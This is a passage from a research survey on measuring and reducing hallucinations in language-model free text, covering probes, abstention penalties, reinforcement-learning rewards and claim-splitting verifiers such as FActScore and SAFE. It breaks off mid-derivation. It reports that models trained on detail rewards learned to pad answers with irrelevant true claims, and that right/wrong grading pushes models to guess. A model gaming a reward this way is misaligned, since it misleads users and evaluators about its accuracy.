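In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove shortcuts by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate. If "Baltimore" is correct and "Gloucester" is wrong, then "Baltimore" followed by "True" and "Gloucester" followed by "False" are appropriate, and the other two combinations aren't. Correct and wrong answers are each paired equally often with "True" and "False",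 so the probe can't succeed by learning that wrong answers tend to be longer or differently phrased.

They trained small neural networks instead of linear probes, using TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Probes trained on the new labels transferred better than those trained on ordinary labels in five of six tests. AUCs were 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval questions and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure people and things. On TriviaQA itself, ordinary labels did better for two of the three models, as we'd expect if the probes trained on them had learned shortcuts specific to that dataset. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

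Removing shortcuts helped, but the transfer was still modest even though all the answers were short. The probes with ordinary labels scored 0.62–0.77 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.92 in Obeso and colleagues' test. Possible reasons include the smaller models and Bhandari and colleagues' decision to keep questions that a model got right only some of the time.

### Detection without a rival answer

Some detectors need a known alternative to the model's answer, which finite-label tasks have but free text lacks. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, tested what happens without one. Their detector blanks out short phrases in the prompt, one at a time, and measures how much the model's preference for its answer over a rival changes. It then deletes the most influential phrase and repeats the process. A classifier uses these changes in preference, along with some hidden states,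 to predict whether the answer is correct.

In the second version, the detector measures only how the probability of the model's own answer changes, and it never receives the rival answer. The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists, trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (DROP).

| Dataset | With a rival answer | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA | 0.90 | 0.87 |
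| TriviaQA | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| DROP | 0.92 | 0.87 |

For this model, the detector keeps most of its accuracy without the rival. The loss can be larger. On DROP, for example, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.91 to 0.73.

Tong and colleagues call the second version open-ended, but in ScientistQA and TriviaQA the model had still chosen between two candidates, and only the detector lacked the alternative. The longest outputs were the worked solutions in GSM8K, where AUCs without the alternative were 0.75–0.79 across three models. Tong and colleagues suggest that removing one phrase from the question reveals little because mathematical errors can arise over many steps. A biography with 20 claims could be similarly difficult, because its prompt may contain little more than the person's name.

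The version with a rival answer also transferred to new subjects. After training only on scientists, it reached AUCs of 0.85–0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Those questions had the same two-candidate format, so the result is not evidence of transfer from short answers to long text.

Their experiments also show that a test can overstate a probe's accuracy if questions about the same scientist can appear in both the training and test data. Allowing this overlap raised the AUC of a competing hidden-state probe from about 0.75 to 0.90, apparently because the probe could use what it had learned about particular people.

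### Choosing a detector from short-answer results

The broadest comparison is *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using responses from four language models. GPT-4o-mini labeled each whole response as correct or hallucinated. Where a detector needed training, the researchers trained it separately on each dataset. The results can show whether the methods that do best on short answers also do best on longer text, but they therefore can't show whether a detector trained on short answers works on longer text.

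We can check this by comparing how the detectors rank on three tasks. The question-answering scores are averages over up to eight datasets, including multiple choice and trivia. The other two tasks are RAGTruth responses and summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset. The table gives the rank correlations between tasks, calculated from the published AUCs, with two versions of one detector counted separately.

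| Model that wrote the responses | Questions and RAGTruth | Questions and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Results on questions are a useful but unreliable guide to choosing a detector for longer text. For Qwen3-14B, a probe called MIND had the highest AUC on both questions (0.78) and RAGTruth (0.84). Asking the model whether its own answer was true had the third-highest AUC on questions (0.74), but scored only 0.54 on RAGTruth.

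Semantic entropy did poorly throughout, with AUCs of 0.59–0.66 on questions and 0.51–0.61 on RAGTruth. Obeso and colleagues reported much higher scores on trivia, perhaps partly because they removed questions that the model answered inconsistently. They also sampled ten answers per question instead of five.

Longer text isn't always harder for a detector. With both Qwen models, several methods did better on RAGTruth than on questions. Summaries were difficult for nearly every method, and no AUC exceeded 0.70, although XSum's reference summaries are only one sentence long. Summaries may be hard to check because the model combines and rephrases parts of the article, so an unsupported statement can look much like a supported one.

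## Do remedies that work on labelled answers reduce false claims in free text?

Abstaining is the simplest remedy for doubtful answers, and it suits closed questions because each has one answer, which the model can either give or withhold. Training models to abstain greatly reduces wrong short answers, but there is little evidence on whether that training alone reduces false claims in long text. Training on free text does reduce those false claims, and the benefit can carry over to closed questions, but the model may leave out things the reader wanted.

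### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a birthday therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why hallucinations persist through later training, since developers optimize their models for such scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty.

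They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the question itself. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

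| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, answering would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 67%.

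In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table gives results as shares of all questions. The share of wrong answers is each model's accuracy minus its published score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
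|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cuts wrong answers by one-third to two-thirds but also lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it improves all four scores.

The models also abstained more when the question included a higher target, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

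### What a penalty rewards in free text

Like semantic entropy, this check fails on whole biographies, because accurate biographies of the same person rarely match. The choice between answering and abstaining also fits free text poorly, since a writer can hedge a doubtful claim, make it vaguer or leave it out. Kalai and colleagues mention such options, but their analysis doesn't cover them.

Suppose a model could include ten facts in a biography. It assigns a 95% probability to each of five facts and 60% to each of the other five, and its errors are independent. Its expected score depends on the scoring rule and on how many of the facts it includes.

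| Scoring rule | Writes nothing | Writes the five surer facts | Writes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 1 point per false claim | 0 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Get 1 point if the text has no false claim | 1 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Gain 1 per true claim, lose 1 per false claim | 0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

An empty biography scores best under the first two rules. Rewarding true claims fixes this but encourages padding. A closed question avoids both problems because it specifies which fact the answer must supply.

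Abstaining is also hard to apply to individual claims. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that replacing a claim with an "I don't know" marker often makes the text incoherent. It proposes keeping the full response and highlighting claims whose confidence falls below the user's target. The highlighting warns the reader but leaves the false claims in the text.

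### Training on short answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. A correct answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. For comparison, they trained other models with a right/wrong reward that gave −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

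The difference matters because the training algorithm compares several responses to the same question. If one response is wrong and another abstains, the right/wrong reward gives both the same score, so the model doesn't learn to prefer abstaining. A three-level reward scores abstaining above a wrong answer, so the model learns to prefer it, while a correct response still earns the most.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B without access to documents, averaged over four sets of short factual questions.

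| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right/wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Right/abstain/wrong | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Training with a right/wrong reward made the model answer every question, which increased both correct and wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. The three-level reward removed more than half of the wrong answers but few of the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B lost more correct answers, which fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

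This kind of training has limits even on short answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that each trained model has a fixed answer rate, so a user can't ask it to be more or less cautious. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, and notes that in an earlier attempt, changing the target did not change the model's behavior.

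Abstention also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, but answered wrongly and with high certainty when the prompt was different. Some remedies that did well on average did much worse on these cases. The study used only short-answer questions, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in long text.

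The most direct test of transfer would be to train a model to abstain on short answers and then count the false claims in the biographies it writes, but *TruthRL*'s main results cover only short questions. The closest evidence comes from image description, where Kaul and colleagues found that training on lists of present and absent objects also made the descriptions more accurate.

### Training on free text

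Researchers who want to improve both formats have tended to include free text in training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate training data and rewards for short and long answers. It also reports that supervising the model's reasoning did not significantly improve long answers.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a single reward for both long text and short answers in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained two Qwen3 models on real user requests that called for facts. A second model compared each whole response with web pages, and the response earned 1 if it contradicted none of them and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on long text and on two sets of closed or short questions, with an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure.

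For Qwen3-8B, the table compares their reward with three alternatives. The first two result columns give the share of claims that were false or unsupported, and the last two give the share of questions answered wrongly.

| Training | Biographies | Other long text (WildHallucination) | PopQA (short answers) | GPQA (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 50.0% |
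| Prefer the more factual of two saved responses | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.1% |
| Reward overall quality, as rated by a model | 80.4% | 50.3% | 68.8% | 48.0% |
| Reward the share of supported claims | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 41.1% |
| Reward responses without contradictions | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.3% |

This is good evidence that a remedy can transfer from free text to closed questions. The improvement on closed questions came from abstaining, not from extra knowledge. When the model had to answer every GPQA question, its accuracy was 48.2% before training and 48.8% after. When it could abstain on PopQA, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%.

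Improvements in one format didn't guarantee improvements in the other. Rewarding overall quality slightly reduced wrong answers to the closed and short questions but increased false claims in long text. The same happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B. For that model, training on pairs of saved responses cut the average share of false claims in long text by 7.5 percentage points but the share of wrong short answers by only 0.2 points. Anyone choosing between these two methods by their short-answer results would have picked the one that increased false claims in long text.

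### Fewer false claims or less content?

The contradiction-based reward gives full marks for "I don't know", so a model could maximize it by declining to answer every prompt. Chen, Asai and colleagues counter this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behavior. In their tests, a weak penalty led to short, uninformative responses, and a stronger one prevented them. They also stopped training if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%.

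With these safeguards, training cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of false or unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. The biographies were much shorter, but nearly all of the lost claims were ones the verifier would have rejected.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reward content more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on generated requests for long factual answers, first on examples of factual reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. If a response contains *T* claims and *F* of them have support, the reward is

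*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *R* is 1 if a language model rates the response above a reference response and 0 otherwise. The weight on detail is λ and the weight on *R* is μ.

The table gives averages over six tests of long text. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

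| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per response | Unsupported claims per response | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | n/a |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

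In the second row, the model made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones, but GPT-4o preferred the original responses. Adding a reward for detail strengthened that preference. The model had learned to pad its responses with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

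The number of supported claims could rise without a separate reward for detail partly because of the "+ 1" in the precision term. A response whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while one with 20 claims, all true, scores 0.95. Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence in it exceeds the current value of *F*/(*T* + 1), so the term works like a confidence target that changes as the text gets longer. If the value is 0.7, adding any claim the model is more than 70% sure of raises the expected score, even if the claim is irrelevant.

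Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with precision and preference as their main model. It halved unsupported claims and increased supported ones by 23%. They tested it only on long text and did not have people check the results. Training also took a lot of computing, because a program had to extract the claims and search the web for evidence. Their faster version cut this from about 2 minutes per response to under 5 seconds, but it needed eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model.

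Counting supported claims doesn't measure whether a response contains what the user asked for, so Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question. They trained two models on 4,000 requests, half of which came with documents. The first reward was 1 if every sentence had support and 0 otherwise, the second measured coverage of the checklist, and the third combined both with a small reward for responses that a language model preferred.

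| Model and reward | Responses with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage score | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Coverage only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
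| Combined | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported responses, but the second model lost more than half its coverage. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved both measures, though it produced fewer fully supported responses than rewarding support alone. Rewarding support alone also hurt performance on other tasks. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

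The support-only reward resembles Chen, Asai and colleagues' reward, which left the number of correct claims almost unchanged. The results may differ partly because Wang and colleagues gave no reward to a response with any unsupported sentence, while Chen, Asai and colleagues penalized only contradictions, so a model could still include facts that the retrieved pages didn't mention. The measures also differ, and a biography could keep the same number of correct claims but lose some of the points that matter most to the reader.

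How errors are counted also affects how much improvement we see. In Wang and colleagues' test of biographies written from memory, the share of fully supported responses stayed near zero with every reward. This is compatible with the large improvement Chen, Asai and colleagues reported for biographies, because theirs still contained about five false or unsupported claims each after training, and hardly any would have passed a test that allows no errors.

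Wang and colleagues chose the contents of each checklist by having two language models write drafts and a third merge them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage and truthfulness, but bases the reward on verified facts that the original model could already state. This avoids pushing the model to cover facts it doesn't know, although a reader may want those facts.

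### Remedies from relation extraction

Yang and colleagues tested DEPTH, the method that greatly reduced hallucinated relations, on eight relation-extraction datasets: four of news, two of scientific text, one of biomedical text and one of general text. Its effect on false claims in free text is therefore untested. The checking step in *ANCHOR-RE* also appears to be untested on free text.

DEPTH's last step would be easier to adapt to free text than its sentence trimming, which depends on two marked entities. In the last step, the model reviews its answers for all the entity pairs in a sentence together and looks for omissions, contradictions and misclassifications. A model could review the claims in a draft biography in a similar way, but it would have no original sentence to check them against.

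DEPTH's training reward would need the most change. Yang and colleagues trained the reward model, which scores answers during training, on only the chosen label and the essential parts of the prompt, so that it wouldn't respond to irrelevant features such as length and style. They left out any explanation the language model wrote. This makes sense when the label is the answer, but it also means a false statement in the explanation doesn't affect the reward. A reward for free text would have to score the explanation and, as the experiments on long answers show, its omissions.

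## How can free text be turned into units that can be scored?

Benchmarks, detectors and training rewards for free text need labels on parts of a text, because a single label for a whole text, such as a biography, doesn't show how much of it is false. The usual approach is to split the text into claims and check each one.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes this biography of an invented engineer:

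> Ada Morrow was a Scottish engineer, born in Leith in 1921. She designed the Calder Bridge, which opened in 1958, and won the Brunel Prize for it. Her work inspires us to this day.

A program or a person scores it in six steps.

1. Split the text into claims that each state one thing. The second sentence becomes "She designed the Calder Bridge", "It opened in 1958" and "She won the Brunel Prize for it".
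2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It opened in 1958" becomes "The Calder Bridge opened in 1958".
3. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as the sentence about inspiration.
4. Search an encyclopedia or the web for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Label each claim as supported or not supported.
6. Combine the labels into a score.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Morrow was a Scottish engineer | Her encyclopedia entry agrees | Supported |
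| Ada Morrow was born in Leith | Her entry agrees | Supported |
| Ada Morrow was born in 1921 | No source gives a year | Not supported |
| Ada Morrow designed the Calder Bridge | Her entry agrees | Supported |
| The Calder Bridge opened in 1958 | It opened in 1956 | Not supported |
| Ada Morrow won the Brunel Prize for the Calder Bridge | She won it for a tunnel | Not supported |

Three of the six claims have support, so the score is 50%. Other reasonable choices would give the same text a different score.

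| Choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave out the birth year, since the evidence doesn't settle it | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Split "Scottish engineer" into two claims | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Keep the sentence about inspiration | 3 of 7, or 43% |
| Check the two factual sentences whole | 0 of 2, or 0% |

### FActScore, SAFE and F1@K

This approach became widespread after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies. A response's score is its claim precision:

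claim precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is the share of claims in a response that the source supports, averaged over the responses in which the model didn't decline to answer. The score gives every claim equal weight. It also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the last two assumptions.

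They collected biographies of 183 people, written by three systems. One group of annotators split the texts into claims, starting from InstructGPT's draft of the split, and another group checked the claims against Wikipedia. Annotators could also label a claim "irrelevant" to the person. In the published figures, irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they count against the system. The last column shows the results without them.

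| System | FActScore | Without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 85.4% |

Removing irrelevant claims helps PerplexityAI the most, because it used a search engine and often copied results that had little to do with the person. The systems compared are long out of date, but the choice to remove such claims affects any model that pads its answers. Removing them can be too generous, since some are irrelevant only because they build on an earlier false claim.

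Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE splits text with nearly the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites vague references, removes claims it classifies as irrelevant, and looks for evidence with Google Search. They also found that the relevance check removes some claims worth checking.

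SAFE's score, F1@K, rewards coverage as well as precision. K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall.

precision (P) = supported claims ÷ all claims

recall (R) = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A response with no supported claims scores 0. The next table compares the Morrow biography with a response whose only claim is that she was a Scottish engineer.

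| K | Full biography (3 of 6 claims supported) | One supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The choice of K can therefore determine which response scores higher, and it has a large effect on published scores. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, at 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, which implies roughly 39 supported claims per response.

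Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' responses, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are in the test. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the same measure with GPT-5, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and report the number of supported claims beside precision. Reporting both seems better, because readers can then see whether a model improved by being more accurate or by writing more.

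### Separate verifiers for separate tasks

HALoGEN, the benchmark from Ravichander and colleagues, extends the approach beyond biographies by defining a unit and a verifier for each of its nine tasks. The last column gives GPT-4's hallucination rate, averaged over the responses in which it didn't decline.

| Task | What gets checked | Verifier | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Each imported package | Python package index | 4% |
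| Finding references for dubious claims | Each title | Semantic Scholar | 33% |
| Summarizing | Each claim | GPT-3.5, given the source | 3% |
| Simplifying text | Each claim | GPT-3.5, given the source | 5% |
| Writing biographies | Each claim | FActScore | 13% |
| Describing meetings that never happened | Whether the response confirms the meeting | Llama-2-70B | Nearly always declined |
| Listing more items than exist | Each item | Program | 65% |
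| Counting items and listing them | Each item | Known list | 63% |
| Answering yes or no, with a justification | The yes or no | Known answer | 86% |

The highest rate comes from a task with closed questions, where the correct answer is always "yes" for questions about prime numbers and always "no" for those about senators and flight routes. A model that leans toward one answer can therefore do extremely badly, so its score is weak evidence of how often its justifications are false.

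Ravichander and colleagues checked 100 of the verifier's verdicts by hand for each of three tasks. They agreed with 91% of its verdicts on claims in summaries, 92% on claims in simplified text and 83% on responses about invented meetings. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time can't reliably measure a hallucination rate of 3%, so the best models' scores on summarization may mostly reflect the verifier's errors.

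Checking every claim is also expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on 400 responses from GPT-4o before they trained cheaper models to do the work. *EAVer* (2026) replaces the fixed sequence of steps with a single trained agent that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and keeps the evidence for reuse.

### Different splits, different scores

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) used GPT-4o to split answers from Microsoft Copilot with four methods, including their own, Claimify.

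| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable content covered | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

DnD extracted nearly four times as many claims as VeriScore. About 3,000 of DnD's claims didn't follow from the text, so a verifier would be checking things that Copilot never wrote. VeriScore made few such mistakes but missed 44% of the checkable content, so false statements there can't affect the score.

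Splitting text into claims has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which we could split into one claim per state. We could also extract "California exists", which is true but uninformative. Claims like this raise precision as padding does, but the splitter adds them rather than the model. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and four overlapping claims about a museum from another.

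A splitter designed for one kind of text may also fail on another. When *MedScore* (2025) applied FActScore's splitter to medical answers, 81.3% of the resulting claims were invalid, although this figure comes from only three answers. In a hand check of 410 claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found only one that misstated the response and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text, but those responses included biographies, which are easier to split.

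Some splitting errors make a model look more accurate than it is. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a text with a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter replaces the false claim with his correct date of birth, the verifier marks the new claim as supported and the model gets credit for a fact it got wrong.

### Lost context

A claim can be faithful to the text and still mislead a verifier. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a text describes John Smith defending government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier might find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and reject the claim, even though it was true in context.

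To measure the problem, they checked each claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible added. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. With SAFE's claims and Google Search, 7.0% of claims lost their support when the context was added and 5.5% gained it. These changes nearly cancel, so the overall score would fall by only 1.5 points. But one label in eight would be different, which matters to anyone who needs the individual labels, for example to train a detector.

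*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context by adding qualifiers to the triples used in relation extraction. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes the triple "France, has population of, 64.5 million" with one qualifier for the year and one for the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, one of the three units is marked wrong instead of the whole claim.

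On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's automatic scores with the largest Qwen3.5 model differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points when the same approach counted each triple and its qualifiers as one unit. The correlation with human scores was about 0.9 either way. Automatic scores can therefore rank texts well even when they don't accurately measure how much of any one text is false.

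No claim size is best for every verifier, according to research summarized in *CREDENCE* (2026). Large claims can let errors through. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system sometimes accepted a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them. Small claims can make a verifier too strict, because it has more details to reject.

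### Missing evidence

The label "not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't settle. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left 42% undecided. Counting every unsupported claim as a hallucination gives a rate of 45%, but the annotators found contradicting evidence for only about one in 16 of those claims.

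Many undecided claims assert a connection, such as one text's claim that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. Search results can confirm the victory and the reputation, but they may not show that one strengthened the other.

Better sources don't remove the problem. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators checked each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites, such as government agencies and newspapers. They found 929 claims supported, 250 refuted and 559 without enough evidence either way. The error rate depends on how we treat those 559 claims.

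| What the rate counts | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Refuted claims, out of claims that the evidence settles | 21% |
| Refuted or undecided claims, out of all checkable claims | 47% |

Almost every claim had at least one page to check, so empty searches can't explain the undecided cases.

The choice of source affects the count of unsupported claims more than the count of supported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure and concluded that this made very little difference. The number of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, but the number of unsupported claims, which is the measure of hallucination, had a correlation of only 0.82.

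### How often do model judges err?

Min and colleagues report that their automatic version of FActScore comes within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no single verifier did this for all three systems. The table shows the scores from different verifiers. "Retrieval" means that the verifier received passages from Wikipedia. The combined method accepts a claim only if a second test, based on word probabilities, also accepts it.

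| Verifier | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Coin toss | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaMA 7B with retrieval | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA 7B with retrieval, combined | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

For text from InstructGPT and ChatGPT, labelling claims by coin toss gave a more accurate total than LLaMA with retrieval. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than LLaMA did, but most of its mistakes were accepting false claims, which made its totals too high. The combined method made mistakes in both directions, and these largely cancelled out. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's individual labels are right.

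Newer judges still make many mistakes. Niwa and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on whether a claim was supported, refuted or lacking evidence. Even when given text from the right web page, the models were correct only 65% to 75% of the time. When they had to find the relevant page among several, the two commercial models did almost as well, but most of the open models did worse.

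All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supporting information. For Sonnet 5, accuracy was 67% on direct answers and 77% on supporting information. Only about a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the average overstates accuracy on the claims that matter most to the reader.

Giving the judge more context can also make its judgments worse. Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full response to the prompt, and instructed the judge to assess only the target claim. One open model, LLM-jp-4, then labeled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, seemingly because it treated the surrounding text as evidence. The two commercial models' labels changed much less.

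### Labeling names and dates in place

Splitting a response into claims rewrites the text, so the label on a claim no longer belongs to particular words. Obeso and colleagues avoided this by having Claude 4 Sonnet label names, dates and similar details in the original response. They discarded any labeled phrase that didn't match the response word for word. This prevents the labeler from checking a detail the model never wrote, which can happen when a splitter corrects a birthday.

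This method can miss false relations between real things. In the Morrow biography, the labeler could mark "1958" as wrong because the bridge opened in 1956. But Morrow did win the Brunel Prize, just not for the bridge, so "won the Brunel Prize for it" is false even though it contains no false name or date.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their instructions require each detail to be correct in context, and the labeler sometimes marks a longer phrase to capture a false relation, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". But the median marked phrase is only 5 tokens long. The method is therefore weakest on false relations, which relation extraction was designed to measure.

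Labeling phrases is harder still without a search tool. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark hallucinated phrases and assign them to one of 11 types. On their test of mostly artificial errors, the best model had an F1 of 76% for marking the right words. But its F1 for naming the type of error was only 36% for misremembered facts and 27% for confused or incomplete ones. The model often labeled these errors as "no hallucination", mainly because it lacked the relevant factual knowledge.

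### Correcting for verifier error

If we know how often a verifier errs, we can estimate the true error rate from the observed one. Obeso and colleagues tested their labeling process on 100 passages. They had a language model paraphrase text from Wikipedia and plant 904 factual errors in it. The process caught 729 of the errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. The observed rate should therefore be

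observed = 0.806 × true + 0.158 × (1 − true)

| True error rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 19.0% | 21% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 36% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 56% |
| 40% | 41.7% | 77% |

When errors are rare, most of the flagged errors are false alarms. A remedy that halved the true error rate from 10% to 5% would lower the observed rate only from 22.3% to 19.0%, so it would seem to remove about a seventh of the errors. If false alarms are independent, a fully correct text with 20 details would have a 97% chance of being flagged at least once.

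Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

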